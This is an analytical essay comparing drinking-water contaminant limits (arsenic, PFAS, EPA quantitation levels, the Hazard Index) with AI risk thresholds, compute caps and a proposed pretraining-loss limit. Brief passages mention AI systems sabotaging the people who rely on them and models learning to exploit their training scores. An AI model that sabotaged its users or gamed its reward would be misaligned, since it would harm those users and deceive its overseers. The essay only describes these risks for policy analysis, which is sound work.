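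People also disagree about how much risk is tolerable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. AI companies accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, even if they don't state what that level is.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, and that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds. The sensitivity in the example supports this caution. But this approach loses much of the benefit of fixing a limit in advance, because a company that treats the limit as one consideration among several can still find reasons to release a model that exceeds it.

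### The thresholds that companies use

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could define these by capability, estimated risk or other measures, and leading developers have mostly chosen capability. Jackson and colleagues found in 2026 that the definitions were still "largely qualitative and/or capability-based". They say that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (help that makes a real difference to an attacker) are too imprecise to enforce consistently. They also stress that a capability test shows whether an ability exists, but not how likely or severe the resulting harm would be.

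One of the four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use known types of chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. In the worked example, "significantly" would have to stand for a number, which could be 2 or 20.

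The threshold for novel weapons is more specific. It applies when a well-funded team could use a model instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists. Notes to the policy suggest a budget of millions of dollars, a pool of hundreds of such specialists and a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. These details make the threshold easier to apply, but they don't include a probability of harm.

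The third threshold concerns AI systems that might sabotage the people relying on them, and it depends on use as well as ability. A system meets this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that made a later global catastrophe much more likely. The fourth, on automated research, has a numerical test based on a doubling of the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met this test.

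Anthropic also reports its conclusions about risk mostly in words. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses terms like "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" in its main claims about misaligned AI. It also records that the company had changed its thresholds for novel weapons and automated research since the previous report. Readers who do not know what probability "low" represents cannot tell whether a change in wording has raised or lowered the risk the company accepts.

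OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two capability levels in each of the three areas. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a "Critical" one could open up unprecedented routes. For self-improvement, a model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant (quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*).

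The High level resembles the worked example because it concerns an increase in an existing risk, although OpenAI does not give the size of the increase. The Critical level concerns new routes to harm, which have a baseline risk of zero. Any multiple of zero is zero, so a regulator would need to set an absolute tolerance instead of a multiple of the baseline.

AI Lab Watch noted that OpenAI's 2025 framework did not yet specify what the company would do about Critical capabilities. This became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not yet rule out that Astra had crossed the Critical level. The company was rewriting the framework that month, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). A developer that adds safeguards as soon as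 it cannot rule out a crossing is in effect using an unquantified safety margin.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the threshold for chemical, biological and similar weapons refers to additional expected harm on a severe scale. This wording is closer to the language of risk, but it does not specify how much additional harm is too much.

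Companies may sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its 2025 chapter on safety and security requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and to justify why using the tiers keeps risk acceptable. They must also apply a safety margin to allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that attackers get around. The Code does not prescribe the size of the margin or a maximum probability of harm. It calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but as Jackson and colleagues observe, it does not define the term, and experts have not agreed on what it means.

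Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that, in established risk management, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable before it analyses the risks. They found that emerging practice in frontier AI often differs from established frameworks. Setting a capability threshold without first stating how much risk is tolerable is one way to depart from that order, and it means nobody can check whether the threshold is in the right place.

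### Marginal risk and its baselines

The marginal risk of an AI system is how much it raises a risk above some baseline. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer this measure for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, as long as people state the increase in absolute terms. Absolute terms matter because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means many more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

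They also found no agreement on the baseline, which could be a world without current AI systems, a world with competitors' systems, or one that also includes the company's own earlier models. The choice can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of an attacker's chance of success, and each new model raises that chance by 40 percent compared with the model before it. After three releases, the chance is 2.7 times what it was at the start. A company that keeps the original baseline would cross the threshold with the third model, while one that resets the baseline at each release would never cross it.

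Anthropic's policy uses more than one baseline. For its novel weapons threshold, the example baseline is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. But the company may also justify going ahead partly by arguing that its systems add relatively little to the risks that other developers' systems already pose. This second baseline rises whenever a competitor releases a more dangerous model.

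Until February 2026, Anthropic's commitment to keep risk at an acceptable level did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic says it changed this because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

That may be true for a company acting alone. But Koessler and colleagues had warned in 2024 that if developers took competitors' expected systems into account, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. Every company could then be right that it added little risk, while the total risk kept growing.

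Anthropic has put some checks on the marginal-risk argument. If the company finds that industry-wide risk is high and uses marginal risk as part of its case for going ahead, it must publish a comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. These checks make the reasoning easier to see, but they do not limit the total risk.

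Even a fixed baseline is becoming harder to observe. As attackers adopt AI, fewer attacks will happen without it, and Jackson and colleagues expect that estimates of the difference AI makes will lack a reliable baseline. Researchers may have to compare how well volunteers do with and without a model.

### Publishing a goal apart from the enforced level

For arsenic, EPA published a health goal of zero, a feasible level of 3 micrograms per litre and a legal limit of 10. AI frameworks seldom separate what would be safe from what the developer will do. Koessler and colleagues would weigh the benefits of AI, and possibly the cost of safeguards, when setting the risk thresholds they propose, so even those thresholds are not health-only goals.

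The nearest equivalent is a table in Anthropic's policy. One column describes what the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risks reliably low, and another describes what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors. At the automated-research threshold, for example, the industry would need a strong argument that even groups backed by leading states could not cause catastrophe by stealing a model. Anthropic plans ambitious security research projects but does not guarantee that level of protection.

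The comparison with water is an imperfect inference. Anthropic attributes the gap between its columns to competition, while the gap between EPA's goal and its limit for arsenic came from treatment costs and the limits of technology. The law also restricts how far EPA's limit may depart from its goal, whereas Anthropic chose both of its columns itself. Anthropic promises to delay development if necessary to meet the industry-wide standard, but only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of competitors.

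A separate goal would show how much safety a company or regulator was giving up, and why. It would also make arguments about marginal risk easier to judge, because a developer could still cite competition as its reason for missing the goal but could not redefine the goal each time a competitor released a new model. If weak safeguards were the main obstacle, researchers would know what to improve, and if it were competition, governments would have a reason to impose the same limit on all developers.

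The difficulty is choosing the goal. If any useful ability might help an attacker slightly, a health-only goal would be zero, as it usually is for carcinogens. That would not help anyone choose between two thresholds above zero. The UK nuclear figures suggest an alternative. Between the unacceptable level of 1 in 10,000 and the broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million, operators in many industries must keep reducing risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI regulator could publish a similar pair of levels without pretending that zero was attainable. But it would have to admit publicly that it tolerated some chance of mass deaths, and defend a number based on very uncertain estimates.

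An unenforceable goal can also have legal consequences, as EPA's goals do for hazardous-waste sites. If an AI company published a strict goal and then released a model that missed it, a plaintiff might use that as evidence against the company. Companies would therefore have a reason to publish a lenient goal or none. This incentive strengthens Koessler and colleagues' case for having regulators set the tolerated risk, since the public would bear most of the harm.

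## Limits set at the lowest level laboratories can measure

A health goal of zero cannot serve as a legal limit because laboratories cannot prove that water contains none of a chemical, only that any amount present is too small to detect. When the goal is zero and large utilities can afford to remove the chemical, EPA therefore usually sets the limit at the lowest concentration that ordinary laboratories can measure reliably. EPA's *PFAS National Primary Drinking Water Regulation* (2024) set the limits for PFOA and PFOS, two of the best-known PFAS, this way.

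### Detecting a chemical and measuring it

An instrument can give a small reading even for clean water, because of electronic noise or traces of contamination in the equipment. The detection limit is the smallest result that a laboratory can reliably distinguish from a clean-water reading. At that level a chemist can say that the chemical is present, but the measured concentration may be badly wrong. The quantitation level (formally the practical quantitation level, or PQL) is the lowest concentration that laboratories can measure within stated limits of accuracy and precision during routine work. For the organic chemicals that EPA regulates, it is often about ten times the detection limit.

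Before EPA can set a quantitation level, laboratories must measure the chemical in the same way. EPA accepts two methods for PFAS, Methods 533 and 537.1. In both, the chemist passes water through a cartridge that traps the PFAS, washes them off with a solvent, separates them in a liquid chromatograph and identifies them by mass in a mass spectrometer. The laboratory must also run blanks and show that background contamination is less than a third of the lowest concentration it reports.

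Laboratories then analyse samples that contain known amounts of the chemical. From these results, EPA calculates the lowest true concentration at which a laboratory's future measurements should fall between 50 and 150 percent of the true value, with 99 percent confidence. This is a wide band. A laboratory that only just met the standard at 4 nanograms per litre could report anything from 2 to 6 for the same water. (A nanogram per litre is one part per trillion, a thousandth of a microgram per litre.)

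Some laboratories measure low concentrations better than others, so EPA combined data from several that took part in studies between 2017 and 2019. It looked for a level that at least 75 percent of laboratories could achieve, with 95 percent confidence. For both PFOA and PFOS, this was 4 nanograms per litre. To show that they remain competent, laboratories that test for compliance must also analyse a test sample at least once a year by each method they use, and their result must be within 30 percent of the true value.

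The quantitation level therefore depends on policy as well as chemistry. It would have been higher if EPA had demanded a narrower error band, and it could have been lower if EPA had accepted a level that only half of laboratories could reach.

### A goal of zero and a limit of 4.0

EPA classified PFOA and PFOS as likely to cause cancer in humans. For PFOA, the evidence included kidney and testicular cancer in people and several kinds of tumour in rats. For PFOS, the evidence was mainly tumours in rats, with some support from human studies. EPA found no evidence of a dose below which the cancer risk disappears, so it applied its default and set both goals at zero.

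Utilities can remove both chemicals with activated carbon, ion exchange or fine membranes. EPA found that these treatments could reduce concentrations to 4.0 nanograms per litre or below at a reasonable cost to large systems. Measurement was therefore the obstacle to a lower limit. EPA estimated that the whole rule, which also covers four other PFAS, would cost $1,548.64 million a year and bring quantified benefits of $1,549.40 million. After also considering benefits it could not quantify, EPA concluded that the rule's total benefits justified its costs so, unlike with arsenic, it did not weaken the limit.

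Water that meets the limit is not necessarily safe, according to EPA's own figures. The agency calculated possible safe doses for effects on development, the heart, the immune system and the liver, ranging from 0.03 to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day. For a 70-kilogram adult who drinks 2 litres a day and gets 20 percent of the safe dose from water, the formula for a health goal gives 0.2 to 1.4 nanograms per litre. EPA did not use these doses to set the goal, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the limit would exceed a health-based level even if neither chemical caused cancer.

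Utilities have until April 2029 to comply. EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026) would give them until 2031, according to the Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*.

### Objections to the limit

Many commenters on the proposed rule objected that it left no gap between the quantitation level and the limit. Utilities normally aim below a limit to avoid violations, and the critics said operators could not reliably tell when they were approaching 4.0. Some suggested a limit of 5.0 or 10.0 instead.

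EPA replied that it had set limits at the quantitation level before, including those for benzene and vinyl chloride in 1987. Commenters had raised similar concerns then, and utilities had complied. EPA also argued that the Act requires the lowest feasible limit, even if operators would prefer a wider margin. Operators could still use readings below 4.0 as a warning, for instance to decide when to replace a carbon filter.

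The critics had a point, because EPA assumes in its cost estimates that utilities will aim for 80 percent of the limit, or 3.2 nanograms per litre, where it considers measurements too imprecise for enforcement. But an operator needs less precision than a regulator, because a series of rising readings is a useful warning even if each one is somewhat inaccurate.

Other commenters doubted that enough laboratories could measure 4.0 nanograms per litre. They predicted repeated quality-control failures, which would mean more retesting, higher costs and fewer laboratories with spare capacity. EPA responded with data from its latest national survey of unregulated contaminants. All the laboratories it approved for the survey could measure PFOA and PFOS at 4 nanograms per litre or lower. The approval programme had 53 laboratories, compared with 21 for an earlier survey, and EPA found another 25 outside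 it that were certified or accredited for the methods.

EPA also reported that 47 of the 53 laboratories, or 89 percent, had confirmed that they could report results at 2 nanograms per litre or less using Method 533. This answers those who thought 4.0 was too low, but it also supports the commenters who wanted a stricter limit because certain laboratories could already measure lower concentrations. EPA replied to these commenters that nobody had shown that 75 percent of laboratories nationwide could reach a lower quantitation level, and that a stricter standard might reduce the number able to do the testing.

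These statements are consistent only if confirming a reporting level of 2 is easier than meeting the full statistical standard. EPA seems to have thought so, since it described the results at 2 as evidence that laboratories could provide useful screening measurements. But the calculation behind 4.0 used data that were at least four years old when the rule came out, so most laboratories may already have been able to measure lower levels by then.

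### How results below 4.0 count

A utility complies if the average of its last four quarterly results at each sampling point, rounded to two digits, is no higher than 4.0. It must count every result below 4.0 as zero in this average. The first row of the table is an example from EPA, and the other two are invented.

| Quarterly results (nanograms per litre) | Average of the results | Average for compliance | Outcome |
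|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.5, 5.0, 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | Complies |
| 3.9, 3.9, 3.9, 15.0 | 6.7 | 3.8 | Complies |
| 4.1, 4.1, 4.1, 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | Violates |

In the second row, people drink water with more PFOA over the year than in the third, but only the utility in the third row breaks the law. Some commenters raised a related objection, that zero is even less accurate than an imprecise measurement and that using it biases the average downward and weakens health protection.

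EPA accepted that the substitution changes the average. It defended the practice as fair because laboratories differ in how well they measure low concentrations. Without the substitution, two utilities with identical water might get different compliance results depending on which laboratory they used. A violation can also force a utility to pay for expensive treatment, so EPA wanted to be highly confident in any result that counts toward a violation. States may adopt stricter rules and count lower results if their laboratories can measure them accurately.

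EPA takes the same low results at face value when it decides how often a utility must test. The trigger is 2.0 nanograms per litre, half the limit. If every initial result at a sampling point is below 2.0, and the other regulated PFAS are below their own triggers, the utility needs to test there only once every three years. Otherwise it must test every quarter. The utility in the first row would comply with the limit, but if those were its initial results, it would have to test quarterly because two were at or above 2.0. After four quarterly results below the limit, the state may let it test yearly, and three yearly results below the trigger can qualify it for testing every three years.

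EPA had proposed a trigger of 1.3 but raised it after commenters said that many laboratories could not measure levels that low. Other commenters wanted it raised to 4.0, so that no decision would depend on a result below the quantitation level. EPA refused because a system just under the limit might then go three years without testing.

The two uses of the data make sense because the mistakes have different consequences. A false reading of 2.5 may result in a few extra tests, while a series of false readings above 4.0 could lead a utility to build a treatment plant it does not need. Community systems must also report results of 2.0 or more to their customers each year as detections. A customer may therefore read that the water contains 3 nanograms of PFOA per litre even though the utility entered zero in its compliance calculation.

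### Adding up a mixture

The same rule limits three other PFAS, known as PFHxS, PFNA and HFPO-DA, to 10 nanograms per litre each. Laboratories can measure all three at 5 or below, so EPA was able to set these limits equal to the health goals. PFNA's limit of 10 comes from toxicology and PFOA's limit of 4.0 comes from what laboratories can measure, so the two limits cannot be used to compare how dangerous the chemicals are.

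Several chemicals can be harmful together even if each is at a level that would be safe alone. EPA therefore created a combined limit, the Hazard Index, for mixtures of at least two of these three chemicals and a fourth, PFBS. The utility divides each concentration by a health-based value, below which EPA expects no harm, and adds the fractions:

Hazard Index = PFHxS ÷ 10 + PFNA ÷ 10 + HFPO-DA ÷ 10 + PFBS ÷ 2,000

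The index must not exceed 1. This invented sample passes every individual limit but fails the sum:

| Chemical | Concentration (nanograms per litre) | Individual limit | Health-based value | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFHxS | 7 | 10 | 10 | 0.70 |
| PFNA | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0.60 |
| HFPO-DA | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0.60 |
| PFBS | 100 | None | 2,000 | 0.05 |
| **Hazard Index** | | | | **1.95** |

Compliance again depends on the average over four quarters, so the utility would break the law if its index stayed at 1.95 all year. EPA rounds the average to one digit, so a violation starts at 1.5 rather than just above 1. Water with an average index of 1.4 passes, although it exceeds the level EPA considers protective by 40 percent.

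Quantitation levels affect the index too, because the utility counts any result below them as zero. Suppose water contains 2.9 nanograms per litre of PFHxS, 3.9 of PFNA and 4.9 of HFPO-DA. Its true index is 1.17, but the recorded index is zero because each result is just below that chemical's quantitation level.

Adding the fractions assumes that the chemicals' effects add up. EPA based this assumption on evidence that the four PFAS cause similar kinds of harm, and on its practice of treating such chemicals as additive unless data show otherwise. It also considered a separate index for each affected organ, but judged the single index less burdensome.

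The index excludes PFOA and PFOS because it would have to divide by their health-based values, which would be zero. EPA considered counting them only at 4.0 or above, but then any amount a laboratory could reliably measure would exceed the index by itself.

The index probably adds few systems to those that need treatment. EPA estimated that 4,100 to 6,700 systems would exceed at least one limit in the rule, but that only 100 to 300 would exceed the index while meeting the limits for PFOA and PFOS. The Environmental and Energy Law Program reports that EPA has since proposed to rescind the index and the three limits of 10.

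### When instruments improve

A national survey that began in 2012 required laboratories to report PFOS at concentrations of 40 nanograms per litre or more, and PFOA at 20 or more. In the survey that began in 2022, both minimums were 4. The chemicals were just as toxic a decade earlier, but if EPA had applied the same reasoning then, it might have set limits ten times higher for PFOS and five times higher for PFOA.

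Better measurement also makes contamination look more widespread. The earlier survey found PFOA above its reporting level in 117 of 4,920 water systems, or about 2 percent. Partial results from the later survey showed PFOA above 4.0 parts per trillion in 11 percent of systems. The surveys covered different sets of systems, but the later survey's lower reporting level probably explains much of the increase.

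A limit at the quantitation level can therefore become tighter without any new evidence of harm. EPA's *Water Treatment Technology Feasibility Support Document for Chemical Contaminants* (2003), part of a review of 68 chemical standards, lists 14 contaminants for which better measurement might allow a lower limit. They include benzene and trichloroethylene, whose limits EPA had set at the quantitation level in 1987. EPA had not decided to change any of the 14 limits, but a utility that builds a plant to meet such a limit risks having to meet a lower one later.

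The European Union's 1980 drinking-water directive limited almost every pesticide to 0.1 micrograms per litre, regardless of toxicity, and the combined concentration of all pesticides to 0.5. The 0.1 limit was roughly the lowest concentration laboratories could detect at the time. Legislators used it as a stand-in for zero, on the principle that drinking water should not contain pesticides, and did not derive it from toxicology. Laboratories can now measure many pesticides at much lower concentrations, but the EU kept the 0.1 limit when it rewrote the directive in 2020.

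EPA assesses pesticides one at a time, and its limits are 3 micrograms per litre for atrazine and 700 for glyphosate, which are 30 and 7,000 times the uniform European limit of 0.1. The uniform limit covers a new pesticide as soon as farmers start to use it, before anyone has worked out a safe level in water. But it can make utilities pay to remove traces that toxicologists consider harmless, and it may be too lax for an unusually toxic substance. The EU sets a stricter limit of 0.03 for a few older insecticides, such as aldrin and dieldrin. For most other pesticides, a result of 0.2 breaks European law, but health officials still have to consult the toxicology to find out whether the water is dangerous.

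## Compute and pretraining loss as measurable limits for AI

Like the European pesticide limit, the thresholds in AI laws apply to what people can measure, whether or not it is dangerous. Nobody can measure danger itself, so legislators chose the number of arithmetic operations in training, which developers can count. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a second quantity, pretraining loss. Both are surrogate measures, easily measured quantities that stand in for a model's ability, which in turn stands in for harm.

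### What a compute threshold covers

A developer can estimate training compute from the design of the model. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer can also estimate compute from the hardware. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they run at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, the total is about 3.1 × 10²⁵. Both examples exceed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and are well below California's 10²⁶.

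In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will be reached. Unless the provider successfully contests the classification, it must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine providers dates from August 2026.

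California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers must count the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a high score. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and is due to take effect in January 2027.

Compute has a practical advantage over most measures of ability because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. A regulator can therefore impose duties before the model exists, which no test of a finished model allows.

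### How better methods erode a fixed number

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given ability fell to a third each year (an invented rate), a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. In the third year it would take 3.7 × 10²⁴, below even the threshold for the European presumption. The same legal limit would then cover only models much more capable than those legislators had in mind.

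This has already begun to affect the 10²⁶ figure. Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside estimates had been far higher, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). SB 53 still covers Anthropic, because it counts any developer that has trained even one model above the line as a frontier developer. But the law requires developers to publish a report with a new release only if the model is a frontier model, which it defines by compute. A company could therefore release its most capable model without that report if it had trained the model efficiently enough to stay below the line.

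Lowering the compute threshold would help for a while, but it would also cover older, less efficient models that nobody worries about. Also, if well-informed observers misjudge the compute used to train a famous model, a regulator cannot check a developer's count without seeing its records.

### What pretraining loss measures

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token in a huge body of text from the tokens before it. To measure the loss, the developer runs the model on text held out of training and records the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities.

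If a model assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the three tokens that came next, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities would be 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. The loss is their average, 0.77. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, about 2.2, which means the model's uncertainty was on average about equivalent to choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. Loss is also called log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better prediction.

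A good predictor can be used to compress text into very few bits, because only the surprising parts take up much space. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) shows that a model's loss, expressed in bits, is the theoretical minimum storage per token for anyone who has the model.

Compute thresholds weaken as training becomes more efficient, a problem that a limit on loss would largely avoid. If a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with a third of the operations, the limit still applies. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus making this point in a personal capacity. Tenobrus was unsure that loss is the right measure, but thought it much better than compute alone because efficiency gains seem to account for much of the speed-up in AI research.

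### Pachocki's proposal

OpenAI revealed its internal loss figures for the first time in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November. Pachocki argues that most modern AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. Tests of particular skills become useless once models master them, whereas loss has remained informative. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and OpenAI has since gone below 0.8. According to *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), Pachocki associates the first level with useful step-by-step reasoning and the second with "transformative capabilities in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics".

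Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. If the figures use natural logarithms, this corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.0, compared with 2.5 for GPT-4. He does not know what these capabilities will be and says developers may not be testing for them.

He also expects the main ways of auditing models to become less reliable, so he asks developers to agree, before anyone uses such models, on how to evaluate them and how to attack one another's safety arguments. He separately asks for the common limits, each of which would hold until developers reached a milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

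As Abu-Fadel points out, Pachocki did not specify the limit or the milestone, or explain who would verify compliance. The window of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of when new abilities will appear, and a prudent limit would presumably be somewhat above it. Sam Altman praised the idea, but OpenAI has not adopted it as policy.

### How soon a limit would take effect

In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, then by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, about seven times as fast.

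Suppose developers agree on a pretraining loss limit 0.05 below the loss of their best current model. They would take 2.3 years to reach it at the earlier rate and about four months at the later rate. If the monitoring milestone took two years to achieve, the limit would never stop anyone at the earlier rate, but at the later rate it would halt pretraining progress for about twenty months.

The later rate is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has put the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. If the earlier rate was 0.022, developers would cover the gap of 0.05 in about three to seven months.

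The break may also reflect a backlog of improvements arriving in one model, which can produce a steep fall that does not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. gw admits that this explanation may be wrong but thinks METR should have included it. It seems at least as plausible as a lasting change of pace, so a regulator should not assume that the rate of 0.156 will continue.

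Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, so the break is less likely to be an accident of OpenAI's data. But two indices that combine many tests of ability show no break at that time. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning, and that gains in this skill can raise test scores while the loss barely moves.

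### Comparing losses between companies

Davidmanheim pointed out that a common limit on pretraining loss would be a problem because companies divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is therefore shorter and easier to guess, so the loss per token is lower even if the model predicts the text no better.

Suppose two companies' models both have a loss of 0.25 per byte (roughly one character of English text). If the first company's tokens average four bytes, its model's loss is 1.0 per token. If the second company's tokens average three bytes, its model's loss is 0.75 per token. Under a limit of 0.8 per token, the first company could keep training, but the second would have broken the agreement. The difference between their per-token losses is 0.25, more than twice the difference between GPT-4's loss of 0.91 and the limit.

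Measuring the loss per byte would solve the problem, since both companies would then report 0.25. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* proposes a similar correction, which divides a model's total loss on a text by the number of tokens another model would use. In reply to the objection, three OpenAI employees said that the adjustment was not hard and that nobody was making a specific proposal yet. Davidmanheim accepted that the wording allowed for an adjustment, but thought that OpenAI should not have left others to explain why fairness required one.

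Measuring loss per byte does not make companies' results comparable if they use different texts. OpenAI uses a sample of its own code and Anthropic uses its own data, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the two curves, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could easily make a shared dataset for all the leading companies (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

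OpenAI acknowledges that its set of held-out text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be a measurement artefact. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change.

A small text sample can make the measured loss too imprecise for a window as narrow as 0.68 to 0.70. Suppose the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5. With 10,000 independent tokens, the average would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.03, which is wider than the window. With a million tokens, the margin would be about 0.003. These figures are invented, and tokens in real text are not independent, so a real test would need more of them. Repeating the measurement on the same text would not reveal the problem, because the result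 would be the same each time. Using a larger and more varied text would fix it and would cost little compared with training a model.

### Ability that loss does not record

The more serious objection is that developers do not stop at pretraining. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and has brought large gains in ability with almost no change in loss. Kaplan demonstrated this with OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives scores on the public version, with ranges of uncertainty:

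| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version | Score on Epoch's public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 (118–131) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 (140–144) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 (144–149) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 (131–139) |

The public score for GPT-4o is for its May 2024 version. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable by about ten points. The public score ranges for these two models do not overlap, so o3's lead does not depend on Anthropic's choice of tests. Among Anthropic's own models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index. Don't Worry About the Vase found little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart, but the score on Epoch's public index rose from 126 to 152.

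A low loss is therefore good evidence that a developer can make a capable model, but a high loss does little to show that the model is weak. A safety limit depends more on the second kind of evidence, because regulators can tolerate some false alarms but need to know that the models they permit are reasonably safe.

Kaplan adds that a limit on loss could make matters worse by giving companies a reason to train smaller models and then apply more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. One concern is that a model rewarded for high scores during training can learn to exploit the scoring. Lorica (2026) also points out the companies' incentive in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

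Pachocki acknowledged that pretraining loss doesn't measure advances made after pretraining, and proposed basing limits on "perplexity and other measurements". Larsen and colleagues see this as a reason to add other limits rather than reject a limit on loss. But they think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a limit on loss might not prevent the development it is most needed to prevent.

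### Gaming the measure and storing up progress

Companies normally want a model's loss to be low, but a limit would give them a reason to raise it, or at least to raise the measured value. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to a letter that occurs in the text.

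An auditor would notice that trick, but milder versions would be harder to spot. If a developer made one token in every hundred about 150 times less likely than it should be, the average loss would rise by 0.05. At its pre-2026 rate, OpenAI needed more than two years to lower its loss by that much. The model might be just as useful, particularly if the affected tokens were rare symbols or unusual formatting.

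Companies could also shift the figure without intending to cheat because, as Kaplan notes, the result depends on how a developer sets up training and formats the test. Larsen and colleagues point out that it would be unclear whether a company was gaming the limit if it trained its model to predict several tokens at once or divided text in an unusual way. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give the model a little extra training to see whether hidden ability returns. They think auditors would probably catch the worst cases and that the standard could improve over time. Davidmanheim has several reservations about the proposal but still thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives.

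Even if everyone complied honestly, researchers could go on finding better training methods without using them in a large model. When the limit was lifted, or if one company broke it, progress could jump to nearly where it would have been without the limit. A rival could also steal the methods in the meantime. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers direct caps on compute, partly because limits on what models can do let these unused methods accumulate.

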